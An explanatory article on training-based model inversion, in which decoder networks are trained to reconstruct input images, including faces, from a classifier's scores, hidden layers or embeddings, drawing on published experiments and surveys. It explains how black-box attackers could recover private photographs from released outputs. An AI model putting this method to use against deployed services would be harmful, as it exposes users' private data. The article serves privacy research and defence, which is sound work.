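# Training-based model inversion: decoder networks that reconstruct inputs from a model's outputs

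## What does it mean to reconstruct an input from a model's output?

Training-based model inversion is a method for working out a machine-learning model's input from its output. A trained model turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a list of scores. To reverse this, someone collects many inputs and the model's output for each, then trains a second neural network to produce the input from the output. Researchers have built such networks to study what information a model keeps about its inputs and to find out whether outputs that look harmless expose private data.

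Reconstruction is a privacy concern partly because people treat outputs casually. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) mentions online services that score a face for beauty or age, and users who post their scores on social media for fun. The score depends on the face, but it is much less clear how much of the face someone could recover from it.

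### A classifier of 530 faces

Yang and colleagues trained a face classifier on FaceScrub, a public dataset from which they managed to download 48,579 photographs of 530 people. They cropped each photograph to the face and converted it to a 64-by-64-pixel greyscale image. The classifier takes one of these images and returns 530 scores, one for each person. It picked the right person for 85.7% of the photographs not used in training. This classifier is the *target model*, meaning the fixed, trained model whose outputs someone wants to turn back into inputs.

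The *output* is whatever the target model releases about an input. The classifier's last layer produces 530 raw scores called *logits*, which can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the 530 numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. With three classes, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10 (about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09). Yang and colleagues took logarithms of the probabilities before decoding, which recovers the logits only up to a shared constant.

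Deployed systems often don't release all 530 scores. A service may return only the few highest, or just the name of the most likely person. *Model Inversion Attacks*, a survey by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), distinguishes between full confidence scores, a label alone, and a hidden representation, meaning numbers from inside the network. An *embedding* is a hidden representation that stands for an input as a fixed-length list of numbers, with similar inputs getting similar lists. A face-recognition system can store one embedding for each enrolled person and compare new photographs with it, without keeping the original pictures.

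The second network is the *decoder*, though papers also call it an inversion model or an inverter. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on deep neural networks, describes the target model as a fixed encoder and the second network as its matching decoder. Together they resemble an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then restore it, except that only the decoder is trained here. The encoder was built for another job, such as recognising faces. The inputs that an attacker gathers to train the decoder are called *auxiliary data*. For the face classifier, they could be photographs of strangers from the internet. The attacker runs each photograph through the target model, and the photograph and its 530 scores form a training pair.

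An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer of an online service can. With *white-box access*, the attacker also has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, which measure how the output would change if, for example, one pixel became slightly lighter. An attacker needs only black-box access to collect input-output pairs for training a decoder. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that real deployments can mix the two, since an attacker may hold the classification layers but have access to the encoder that precedes them only through an online interface.

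### Why many inputs fit one output

If a simple model computes f(a, b) = a + b and outputs 5, the input could have been (2, 3), (1, 4), (−7, 12), (0.5, 4.5), or any of infinitely many other pairs. Each of these pairs is a *pre-image* of 5, an input that would produce that output. No algorithm can tell from the output alone which pair was used, because addition discards that information. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has one that changes greatly when the data change slightly. Recovering a and b from their sum is ill-posed because it has infinitely many solutions.

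Narrowing down the inputs that fit an output requires a *prior*, which is what someone knows about likely inputs before seeing the output. Suppose a and b are the rolls of two dice and the output is their sum, 5. The possible inputs are (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1), which are equally likely if the dice are fair. If the first die is loaded and nearly always lands on 4, (4, 1) is a good guess. But if that belief is mistaken and the die is fair, (4, 1) still fits the output and is wrong three times in four.

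A decoder learns its prior from its training data. One trained on thousands of auxiliary faces will draw a nose under two eyes even if the model's scores contain no information about the nose. A sharp, plausible picture is therefore weak evidence on its own that the output preserved the details it shows. Some of the detail came from the output and some from the prior, and nobody can tell which by looking at the picture.

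Yang and colleagues define the ideal answer for the face classifier along the same lines. Among all the images x for which the target model f returns the observed output y, choose the one that is most probable under the attacker's prior p:

x̂ = argmax p(x), subject to f(x) = y

The candidates are the pre-images of y, meaning the inputs x for which f(x) = y, and p(x) determines which one to choose. Nobody can do this search exactly for a deep network, so practical methods approximate it.

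This ambiguity also occurs in deep classifiers. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) shows three generated faces that a classifier assigns to the same person with scores close to 1.0. The faces differ strongly from one another, and none has the person's characteristic features. An attacker who had only that score could hardly tell these faces from a good likeness. However, the three faces match on only one score, and an attacker who had all 530 scores for a photograph could rule out many more candidates.

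### How much room the output has

Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much information about an input its output can hold. At 8 bits a pixel, a 64 by 64 greyscale picture takes 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768 bits. A label that names one person out of 530 carries at most log₂ 530, or about 9 bits. The full list of 530 scores can hold far more, since it takes 530 × 32 = 16,960 bits if each score is a 32-bit number.

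The output still has only about half as many bits as the picture. There are 2 to the power 32,768 possible pictures and at most 2 to the power 16,960 possible outputs, so on average at least 2 to the power 15,808 pictures share each output. Nearly all of these pictures look like television static, so a prior over faces rules them out.

The 16,960 bits are only an upper limit on the information in the output. The output is informative only to the extent that it varies with the input. A broken classifier that returned the same 530 scores for every photograph would still output 16,960 bits, but they would reveal nothing about the photograph. A working classifier's scores vary, but much less freely than 530 unrelated numbers would. Each score lies between 0 and 1, a range that uses only about a quarter of the patterns available to a standard 32-bit floating-point number, and the scores must add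 up to 1. When the classifier is confident, one score is near 1 and the other 529 are near 0. Whatever distinguishes two photographs of the same person may then lie in very small numbers, which a decoder can fail to exploit and a service can remove by rounding.

The figure of 32,768 bits for the picture is also misleading, in the opposite direction. Anyone who already had the 48,579 FaceScrub photographs could identify one of them with fewer than 16 bits, since 2 to the power 16 is 65,536. About 9 of those bits would identify the person, and between 6 and 7 more would select one of that person's photographs, given an average of about 92 per person. The number of bits an attacker needs depends on what the attacker already knows, and a bit count cannot predict how good a reconstruction will be. Finding that out requires training the decoder and comparing its pictures with the originals.

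### One name for several tasks

Papers use the name "model inversion" for two goals, which correspond to the split between 9 bits for the person and 6 or 7 for the photograph. *Input reconstruction* means recovering the particular input that produced a particular output, such as one photograph with the head turned a certain way. *Class reconstruction* means producing a typical example of a class, such as a recognisable face for one of the 530 people. An attacker who has only a label can attempt only class reconstruction, because the label is the same for all 92 photographs. Yang and colleagues call the two tasks data reconstruction and training class inference. The formal difference is small. Input reconstruction requires an image that reproduces the whole observed output, while class reconstruction only requires one entry, the chosen person's score, to be high.

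Much of the literature uses "reconstruction" to mean class reconstruction. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) describes the common formulation as reconstructing an input that the target model is likely to classify under a given label. Struppek and colleagues compare the attacker to a sketch artist who draws a face from what the model has learned. They add that the likeness is limited because a classifier needs only the features that distinguish one person from the others and may never learn the rest of the face.

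Papers also differ on whose data is reconstructed. A decoder estimates whatever input produced the output, which may be a photograph that a user submitted yesterday and that was not used to train the target model. An attacker seeking training data starts from the model itself and tries to recover the examples used to train it. Zhou and colleagues define model inversion by this second aim, as recovering training data or sensitive characteristics that the model represents. Fang and colleagues do the same, but add that attacks on language models also target users' inputs and the prompts that precede them. Wen and colleagues, who take data reconstruction to mean recovering the entire training set, complain that the field has no agreed formal definition.

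NIST (2025), the US standards agency, states that model inversion "cannot directly reconstruct the training data" of a model. The agency is referring to class representatives, and the statement is fair for those. It does not apply to an attacker who obtains the full scores for one user's photograph and feeds them to a decoder. This attack does not require the target model to have memorised anything, because the scores depend on the photograph the model has just processed.

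Some related attacks have their own names. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a given record was in the training set. In gradient inversion, the attacker works from the gradients that participants share while training a model together. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) also distinguishes inversion from training data extraction, in which the attacker prompts a generative model until it repeats passages of its training data word for word.

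### Three ways to invert a network

Yang and colleagues divided earlier work into optimisation-based and training-based methods. Three years later, Struppek and colleagues added a third category, architecture-based methods.

*Optimisation-based inversion* runs a new search for each output. The attacker starts from a candidate input and adjusts it until the target model's output is close to the desired one. The search usually needs gradients, which require white-box access, and a prior that keeps the result looking natural.

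*Training-based inversion* does most of its computation in advance, by training a decoder on auxiliary data. The trained decoder then estimates the input from any new output in a single pass.

*Architecture-based inversion* relies on a network built from reversible steps. Each output comes from exactly one input, and running the steps backwards computes that input.

Later surveys use different categories. Wen and colleagues keep the optimisation-based and training-based labels but exclude invertible architectures and add "analysis-based" attacks, which derive training examples from a mathematical result about how certain networks learn. Of the ten attacks they benchmark, seven are optimisation-based, and only the two training-based attacks work with black-box access. Zhou and colleagues use just the optimisation-based and training-based families for images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025),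 in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, list gradient-based, generative and optimisation-based methods.

Fang and colleagues, whose revised survey covers work up to 30 April 2026, group attacks mainly by the kind of data. They count trained image decoders among the early attacks and say these work well only on shallow models and greyscale images. That judgment seems too broad, because their own table of black-box attacks includes P2I-MI, a later method that also trains an inversion network and pairs it with a modern image generator.

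Wang and Luan list five families: optimisation-based, learning-based, generative, representation-space, and prompt- or explanation-guided. These families overlap. For example, a decoder that reconstructs a face from a stored embedding is learning-based because of its method, but it also belongs to the representation-space family because it works on an embedding. Sorting by method alone removes most of the overlap, but some attacks combine methods. C2FMI, which Fang and colleagues describe, trains an inverse network to find a good starting point and then optimises from there.

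## How is a convolutional decoder trained, and what does it recover?

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders on the outputs of AlexNet to find out what information about a photograph remains in an image classifier. AlexNet sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, such as school bus and bell pepper. Its first five layers, CONV1 to CONV5, are convolutional. Each slides small filters over its input and produces a grid of numbers, so every number corresponds to a place in the picture. The last three layers, FC6 to FC8, are fully connected. Each number in them depends on the whole previous layer, and the numbers no longer form a grid. FC8 produces the 1,000 logits.

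### The recipe

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders on photographs from ImageNet, the collection AlexNet had been trained on. They ran each photograph through AlexNet, keeping its weights fixed, and paired the photograph with the output of the layer they wanted to invert. They trained a separate decoder for each layer. In each training step, the decoder turned a batch of 64 outputs into pictures. The training program added up the squared pixel differences between these pictures and the original photographs, then changed the decoder's weights slightly to lower the total. Training took 15 passes through the collection for the shallower decoders and up to 60 for the deeper ones.

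Black-box access is enough for this if the attacker can see the output being inverted. Attackers are more likely to see the final scores than the output of a hidden layer. The trained decoder reconstructs a new image in one forward pass, which took about 5 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

The decoder for the last layer has to expand 1,000 logits into a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels:

| Stage | Size of the result |
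|---|---|
| AlexNet's logits | 1,000 |
| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 after each |
| Rearrangement into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 |
| First up-convolution | 8 × 8 × 256 |
| Second up-convolution | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Third up-convolution | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| Fourth up-convolution | 64 × 64 × 32 |
| Fifth up-convolution | 128 × 128 × 3 |

The first two numbers in each grid's size are its height and width, and the third is the number of values at each position. An up-convolution doubles the height and width by putting each value in the top left corner of a 2 by 2 block and filling the other three places with zeros. It then slides 5 by 5 filters over the enlarged grid to spread the values into the gaps. In the final grid, the three values at each position are red, green and blue.

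The result has 49,152 numbers, about 49 for each input logit. The decoder has about 40 million weights, more than 90% of them in the fully connected layers, which turn scores with no spatial arrangement into a coarse 4 by 4 layout. The up-convolutions then fill in that layout with comparatively few weights.

### Why squared error produces blur

Many photographs can produce nearly the same logits, but the decoder returns only one picture for them, and squared error determines which one. Suppose that, given the output, a certain pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Predicting either 0 or 1 is right half the time and wrong by 1 the other half, so the expected squared error is 0.5. Predicting 0.5 is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25. Training therefore pushes the decoder towards grey, even though none of the photographs that fit the output has a grey pixel there.

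The same argument works for any distribution of pixel values. Let x be the pixel's true value, φ the output and g the decoder's prediction. Let m be the average of x over all the photographs that produce φ, with common photographs counting for more than rare ones. Write x − g as (x − m) + (m − g) and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because x − m does, which leaves:

E[(x − g)² | φ] = E[(x − m)² | φ] + (m − g)²

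The first term on the right is the pixel's variance, which does not depend on g. The second term is zero when g = m. The training loss is a sum over pixels, so the picture that minimizes it is the weighted average of all the pre-images. Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the expected pre-image. In practice, almost every output in the training set is paired with only one photograph. The decoder still averages, because it produces similar pictures from similar outputs and cannot fit each photograph separately.

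The reconstruction is sharp where the target model's output and the prior together nearly determine what was there, and blurred where they leave several possibilities open. For example, if the output makes white nine times as likely as black for a pixel, the best prediction is 0.9, close to white, and the expected squared error is 0.09. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a sign of how much variation a layer discards. But a decoder that is too small or poorly trained also produces blur, so blur can overstate how much information the target model has discarded.

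### What the decoders recovered

Before turning to AlexNet, Dosovitskiy and Brox tested the method on older, hand-designed descriptions of images. One of these, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), divides a greyscale image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within a cell. They defined the error as the distance between the reconstruction and the original, divided by the average distance between images in the test set. Picking another test image at random would give an average error of 1.

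Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder reconstructed images from HOG features with an error of 0.24, compared with 0.61 for the earlier method Hoggles and 0.63 for an earlier optimisation-based method by Mahendran and Vedaldi. They acknowledge that the comparison favours their decoder, because its training minimises this kind of error.

The colours in these reconstructions come from the prior, since HOG is computed from a greyscale image and contains no colour. The decoder often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly. People sometimes came out grey, which is what averaging should produce when clothes could be any colour, and occasionally the decoder produced a definite colour that was wrong.

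Reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers were very close to the original pictures, although fine detail faded towards CONV5. Those from the fully connected layers were blurry, but even reconstructions from the logits kept the colours and the rough positions of large objects, including for test photographs that neither network had trained on. A classifier has no obvious need to record an object's position, and Dosovitskiy and Brox had expected far less of this information to remain.

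They report that the error roughly doubled between CONV5 and FC6. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) reports a smaller increase for the same method, from 35% to 51%, a factor of about one and a half. In both cases, the large increase comes at FC6, where the grid disappears. From 51%, the error rises only to 56% at FC7 and 58% at FC8, although FC8 has less than a quarter as many values as FC7.

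AlexNet's later layers could have lost the detail because they are too small to hold it, or because training for classification did not require them to keep it. To separate these explanations, Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained autoencoders with the same structure as AlexNet plus decoder, allowing training to change AlexNet's weights as well. The autoencoders reconstructed images almost perfectly from CONV5 and had much lower errors than the decoders at the higher layers. Their reconstructions from the fully connected layers were still blurry, so layer size accounts for part of the loss. The rest comes from AlexNet's training for classification.

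Exact values mattered little in some layers. Dosovitskiy and Brox replaced every non-zero number in FC6 with the same positive constant, which preserved only whether each number was zero, and the reconstructions hardly changed. FC6 has 4,096 numbers, so nearly everything the decoder used fits into 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. Setting a random half of the numbers to zero degraded the reconstructions more. Rounding an output may therefore hide less about the input than expected, at least in a hidden layer like FC6.

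In another test, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue copies, and computed the logits for each. They gave the decoder all 1,000 logits, then only the five largest with the rest set to zero, then all except the five largest. With all the logits, the decoder reproduced the apple's colour. Removing the five largest made little difference, whereas keeping only those five lost most of the picture. They concluded that most of the information about the image is in the small logits of categories that the classifier did not predict.

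If so, a service that returns only its top five categories reveals much less than one that returns all of them. However, the evidence is a set of example pictures, without measured errors. Zero is also an ordinary logit value and does not mark a missing score, so the altered lists were unlike anything in the decoder's training data. A decoder trained from the start on five scores might do better.

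### Sharper pictures

Pixel error can be lower for a picture that any viewer would call worse. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) give the example of black and white zebra stripes. A reconstruction that has the stripes right but shifts them sideways by one stripe is wrong at every pixel. A plain grey rectangle has no stripes, but its error at every pixel is only half as large.

Their remedy adds two terms to the loss. One is a *perceptual loss*, which passes the reconstruction and the original through another network, the comparator, and measures the squared distance between their features. Small shifts in the image change these features little, while missing edges or texture change them a lot. The comparator in the main experiments was AlexNet itself, up to CONV5.

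*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) later gave this idea wider support. In its tests against a large set of human similarity judgements, distances between deep features matched the judgements much better than pixel distances did. The advantage held across several network designs, including networks trained without labels. The paper also introduced LPIPS, a similarity measure now common in work on reconstruction.

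A perceptual loss on its own fails, because many images that look nothing like photographs produce the same features as a real one. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore added an *adversarial loss*. A second network, the discriminator, trains alongside the decoder to estimate the probability D that a picture is a real photograph. The decoder's loss includes −log D for each of its pictures, which is large when the discriminator recognises the picture as artificial. They kept the pixel term as well, so the full loss is a weighted sum:

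L = λ₁ · (feature error) + λ₂ · (−log D) + λ₃ · (pixel error)

They then removed terms from the loss and reconstructed images from FC6. With the pixel term alone, the pictures were too smooth. With the pixel and adversarial terms, the pictures were sharp but their objects didn't match those in the original, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blurry average satisfies both terms. Without the adversarial term, the pictures were noisy. Without the pixel term, they were good except for flaws at the borders, but training was less stable.

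The next table compares the blurry 2015 decoder with the sharper 2016 one. Pixel error is the same normalised distance as before, given as a percentage. Feature error is the corresponding distance between AlexNet's features for the original and for the reconstruction.

| AlexNet layer | 2015 decoder, pixel error | 2016 decoder, pixel error | 2016 decoder, feature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONV5 | 35% | 43% | 37% |
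| FC6 | 51% | 55% | 48% |
| FC7 | 56% | 61% | 45% |
| FC8 | 58% | 63% | 29% |

The sharper pictures have a higher pixel error at every layer. The 2016 decoder also has more convolutional layers, so the fairest comparison is with a version of it trained on pixel error alone. When reconstructing images from FC6, that version had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. Training with the full loss raised the pixel error to 55% but lowered the feature error to 48%.

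Some of the improvement in feature error came from using AlexNet both as the comparator during training and to measure the error afterwards. When Dosovitskiy and Brox instead used a comparator trained on unlabeled video, the feature error still fell to 57%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on using the same network for both.

Sharper reconstructions unavoidably lose some pixel accuracy. A decoder that returned one pre-image at random, as sharp as a real photograph, would have twice the expected squared error of one that returned the average (0.5 instead of 0.25 in the black-or-white example). The sharp picture is useful for recognising what was in the photograph, but it is a worse guide to how much the output revealed, because it lacks the blur that marked the uncertain parts. Several reconstructions would show that uncertainty, but this decoder produces only one for each output.

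### A generator conditioned on logits

Even with the new losses, reconstructions from the logits looked distorted. In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) judged that a person could identify the object in only about half of eleven published examples. They suspected that the decoder, rather than the logits, was causing the distortion, so they used a stronger decoder.

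Their decoder is a conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN, which pairs a generator and a discriminator and gives both some information about the desired picture. They started from BigGAN, an image generator that normally receives a category label, and supplied the full list of logits z instead. The logits do not enter the generator only at the bottom. At many points inside it, a normalisation step brings each channel to a standard mean and spread, and two small networks then compute from z how far to stretch and shift that channel:

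y′ = γ(z) · (y − mean) / (standard deviation) + β(z)

The logits influence the picture at every scale, from the coarse layout to the texture. The generator also receives 120 random numbers, which mostly change the pose, size and position of objects.

The discriminator gives an image the score (w + Wz) · Ψ(image), where Ψ is a deep network that turns the image into a list of features, and w and W are learned weights. The w term measures how natural the image looks, and the Wz term measures how well it fits the logits. The generator is trained to raise this score, with no separate pixel or perceptual term.

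Teterwak and colleagues trained these decoders at 64 by 64 pixels for three ImageNet classifiers, and tested them on images that neither the classifiers nor the decoders had trained on. The classifiers were a standard ResNet-152, a standard Inception-V3, and a ResNet-152 with *adversarial training*. Adversarial training includes images with tiny changes chosen to make the classifier fail, so that the classifier becomes robust to such changes. It is unrelated to the adversarial loss of a GAN.

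Four people compared pairs of reconstructions for 64 images and picked the one closer to the original. When both methods inverted the robust ResNet, they preferred the new decoder to the 2016 method in 87.5% of comparisons. With the new decoder, they preferred reconstructions from the robust ResNet to those from the standard one in 76.5% of comparisons. They preferred the standard ResNet's reconstructions to Inception's in 52.7%, which is too close to an even split to mean much with 256 judgements.

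Reconstructions from the robust ResNet also had the best average LPIPS score (lower is better), at 0.314, compared with 0.376 for the standard ResNet and 0.388 for Inception. But the 2016 method scored slightly better than the new one, 0.309 to 0.314, even though human judges clearly preferred the new one. Teterwak and colleagues attribute this to the 2016 method's training loss, which closely resembles LPIPS.

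Earlier optimisation-based work had also produced better reconstructions from robust classifiers, but it was unclear whether the robust networks kept more information or just gave the search more useful gradients. The decoder uses no gradients from the classifier, so its results favour the first explanation. The results come from a single robust network, but they suggest that defending a classifier against manipulated inputs can make its outputs reveal more about its inputs.

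The reconstructions preserved colour, texture and background well, but often lost left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects, such as how many hockey players there were. The classifiers' training data had included mirrored and shifted copies of images, which probably made them insensitive to orientation and position. The decoder reconstructed misclassified photographs about as faithfully as correctly classified ones, so the network retained information about an image's appearance even when it gave the wrong label.

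Teterwak and colleagues also ran the reconstructions back through the classifier. The robust ResNet gave the reconstruction the same label for only 54% of the originals it had labelled correctly, and the standard ResNet for 49%. A true pre-image would reproduce all 1,000 scores, but about half of these convincing pictures don't even reproduce the top category.

In another experiment, they added the same constant to every logit before decoding. Softmax cancels such a shift, so classifier training gives it no meaning. But for the robust ResNet, the shift changed the contrast and sharpness of the reconstruction, and brightening a photograph shifted its logits systematically. Raw logits can therefore carry visual information that the probabilities lack, although Dosovitskiy and Brox had treated the two as equivalent in 2015.

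Teterwak and colleagues showed the limits of the prior by turning photographs on their side. The decoder reconstructed textures such as undergrowth fairly well, but it badly distorted animals, which are nearly always upright in ImageNet.

### Decoders for modern image encoders

General-purpose encoders, which turn an image into features that many other systems can use, have largely replaced classifiers like AlexNet. People who build image generators have revived the decoder method for these encoders. They freeze the encoder and train a decoder to reconstruct images from its features, but they do this to get a good feature space for generating images rather than to study privacy.

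In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to reconstruct images from the outputs of three encoders. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, SigLIP2 learned by matching images to text, and MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images. All three are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and produce a token, or list of numbers, for each patch. The decoder is also a transformer, and its loss combines absolute pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial term, much like the 2016 loss.

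Encoders trained to capture meaning can retain the detail needed for reconstruction, though many researchers had assumed they would discard it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with rFID, which passes originals and reconstructions through another network and compares the statistics of the two sets. Lower scores are better. The decoders scored 0.49 for DINOv2, 0.53 for SigLIP2 and 0.16 for MAE. SD-VAE, the autoencoder used in many image generators, scored 0.62, even though its encoder was trained for reconstruction.

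These scores are weaker evidence about inversion than they seem, because rFID never compares a reconstruction with its own original. Returning the original photographs in shuffled order would give a perfect rFID of zero. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports PSNR, which compares each reconstruction with its original, pixel by pixel. PSNR converts the mean squared error to a logarithmic scale in decibels, and higher is better.

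Using only the last layer of DINOv3-L, a newer encoder, the decoder reached an rFID of 0.60 and a PSNR of 18.93 decibels. The rFID is about the same as SD-VAE's, so the pictures are realistic as a set, but the PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11% of the range from black to white. When Singh and colleagues gave the decoder the sum of the last 23 of the encoder's 24 layers, the rFID fell to 0.18 and the PSNR rose to 27.03 decibels, a typical error of about 4.5%. The earlier layers therefore contained detail that was hard to recover from the last layer alone.

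*DecQ* (2026) instead adds a small set of learned tokens that gather detail from the middle layers of a frozen encoder. Neither method helps an attacker who sees only the final features, since both need access to the encoder's internal layers.

In *UniSpace*, Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how reconstruction worsens with depth in SigLIP2, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox had done for AlexNet. They trained a decoder at each of several depths and tested how well the features there classified images. Between the first step, which converts patches to tokens, and the last layer, classification accuracy rose from 0.93% to 81.29%. PSNR fell from 39.29 to 20.96, so the typical pixel error grew from about 1% to about 9%.

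Yan and colleagues then replaced that first step with a random one, kept the later layers unchanged, and retrained the decoders. PSNR at the last layer rose to 24.66, so the later layers can carry more detail than they normally do. They conclude that SigLIP2 suppresses detail because of how it learned to process ordinary images, which fits the autoencoder result for AlexNet. The random version is useless for recognition, so it serves only as a diagnostic.

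### A grid of patches or a single vector

All of these results rely on the encoder returning a large output. SigLIP2 divides a 256 by 256 image into 256 patches and returns a token of 768 numbers for each, or 196,608 numbers in total. A colour image of that size also has 196,608 values (256 × 256 × 3), so by this count the encoder has not compressed it. Each token also still corresponds to a known position in the image.

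Many systems keep only a *pooled* vector, one list of numbers that summarises the whole image. A vision transformer often produces this vector through an extra "class token" that collects information from all the patches. The vector has 768 numbers, which makes it 256 times smaller than the grid. AlexNet's reconstructions deteriorated most at a similar point, between the grid of CONV5 and the single list of FC6.

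*Adapting Self-Supervised Representations as a Latent Space for Efficient Generation* (Gui, Schusterbauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that decoders trained on the class token alone produced poor reconstructions when the encoder stayed frozen. The paper notes that earlier generators starting from a single embedding made by CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with captions, produce variations on an image instead of the image itself. It suggests that CLIP's training does not require the encoder to record exact positions.

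The reconstructions became faithful, with an rFID of 1.85, only after training had adjusted the class token's starting values so that it gathered more visual detail. The rest of the encoder stayed the same, but even this small change means that the target model is no longer fixed. Someone who holds a vector from an unmodified encoder cannot make it store more detail, so the poor result from the frozen encoder is the relevant one for inversion.

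## What does an autoregressive density model add?

The decoders of Dosovitskiy and Brox return one picture for each output, and training on squared error makes that picture an average of the photographs consistent with the output. Nash, Kushman and Williams (2019), in *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models*, trained decoders to learn the whole distribution p(x | h) of inputs x given a layer's output h. Sampling from this distribution several times gives several candidate inputs for one output. If the decoder has learned the distribution well, comparing the samples shows which features the output determines, because those stay the same while the others vary.

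### One pixel at a time

Suppose that, given some output, two neighbouring input pixels are equally likely to be black then white or white then black. Averaging these possibilities gives two grey pixels, and choosing each pixel independently gives matching colours half the time. An autoregressive model can avoid both errors by choosing the first pixel at random and giving the second the opposite colour.

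An autoregressive model does this for a whole image. It puts the D pixels in a fixed order, left to right and top to bottom, and predicts each one from those before it:

p(x | h) = p(x₁ | h) · p(x₂ | x₁, h) · … · p(x_D | x₁, …, x_{D−1}, h)

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact for any distribution. The approximation comes from the network that estimates the factors. Sampling is slow because the network has to run once for every pixel, or 1,024 times for a 32 by 32 picture. Training is faster because the earlier pixels all come from the original photograph, so the network can compute every factor in one pass.

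Nash and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a convolutional network whose masked filters hide the current pixel and all later ones, so the network cannot use a pixel's own value to predict it. For colour images, the network models the distribution of pixel values as a mixture of ten bell-shaped curves. For greyscale digits, it gives a separate probability to each of the 256 shades. Both kinds of distribution can have one peak at black and another at white.

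The output h enters the network as added biases. If h is a list of numbers, a learned linear map turns it into one bias per channel, which the network adds at every position in each block. If h is a grid from a convolutional layer, the network resizes it and computes a separate bias for each position, which preserves the grid's spatial layout.

Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, where θ stands for the decoder's weights:

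L = −E[log p_θ(x | h)]

The loss is low when the decoder gives a high probability to the input that produced h. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. In the two-pixel example, the best decoder gives the first pixel's true colour a probability of ½ and the second pixel's a probability of 1. Its loss is −ln ½, or about 0.693 nats, which equals the one bit that the output leaves undecided.

Squared error is a special case of this loss. Suppose the decoder has to describe the pixels with a spherical Gaussian, meaning that each pixel varies independently around its own mean and all have the same fixed spread σ. If f(h) is the picture made up of the means, then:

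−log p(x | h) = ‖x − f(h)‖² / (2σ²) + (D/2) · log(2πσ²)

The second term does not depend on f, so minimising this loss is the same as minimising squared error. The 2015 decoders were therefore already density models, but they could not represent two peaks or any dependence between neighbouring pixels. A sample from one would be the blurred average with independent noise added to each pixel.

A GAN can also produce several pictures for one output, as Teterwak and colleagues' generator does, but its loss doesn't ensure the right amount of variety. A generator that returned the same convincing picture whatever its random numbers were might still fool the discriminator. Nash and colleagues compared samples from their PixelCNN++ model with those from SGAN, a stack of GANs that inverts a classifier layer by layer. SGAN's samples varied less, even though its designers had added a term to the loss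 to keep them varied, with a weight that has to be chosen by hand.

Log-likelihood training needs no such term, because a decoder that assigns almost no probability to an input that occurs has a very large loss. But the same penalty pushes an imperfect decoder to spread its probability too widely, over inputs that do not fit the output.

### From test loss to mutual information

A density decoder's loss on test images also gives a lower limit on how much information h carries about x. The entropy H(x) measures the uncertainty about the input before anyone sees h, and H(x | h) measures the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. *Mutual information* is the difference:

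I(x; h) = H(x) − H(x | h)

Two fair dice, for example, have 36 equally likely results, an uncertainty of log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. Learning that their sum is 5 leaves four possible results, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so this sum provides 3.17 bits of information. Mutual information is the average of that figure over all the sums, weighted by their probability.

For photographs, nobody knows the true p(x | h), but the decoder's distribution p_θ can stand in for it. Writing log p_θ as log p − log(p / p_θ) and averaging over real input-output pairs gives:

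−E[log p_θ(x | h)] = H(x | h) + E[KL(p ‖ p_θ)]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the decoder's distribution is from the true one and is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(x | h), and it follows that:

I(x; h) ≥ H(x) − loss

A better decoder has a smaller divergence and gives a tighter bound. Nash and colleagues estimate the loss by averaging over test images.

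H(x) is also unknown for photographs, but it is the same for every layer and every classifier on the same dataset. Nash and colleagues therefore leave it out and report the negative loss, which is enough to compare them. A second density model could estimate H(x), but its loss would also be too high, and the difference between the two losses would no longer be a guaranteed lower bound.

### What the samples showed

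Nash and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets of small images: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits), SVHN (colour photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of object). Each classifier has two convolutional layers (CONV1 and CONV2), then a fully connected layer of 256 numbers (FC3), then ten logits. The classifiers correctly labelled 99.6% of test images on MNIST, 93.3% on SVHN and 81.6% on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each layer.

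Samples from CONV1 were almost indistinguishable from the originals, and those from CONV2 differed only in fine detail. Samples from FC3 varied much more, especially for CIFAR-10, but kept colours, textures and the structure of objects. For MNIST, even samples from the ten logits reproduced a digit's slant and handwriting style.

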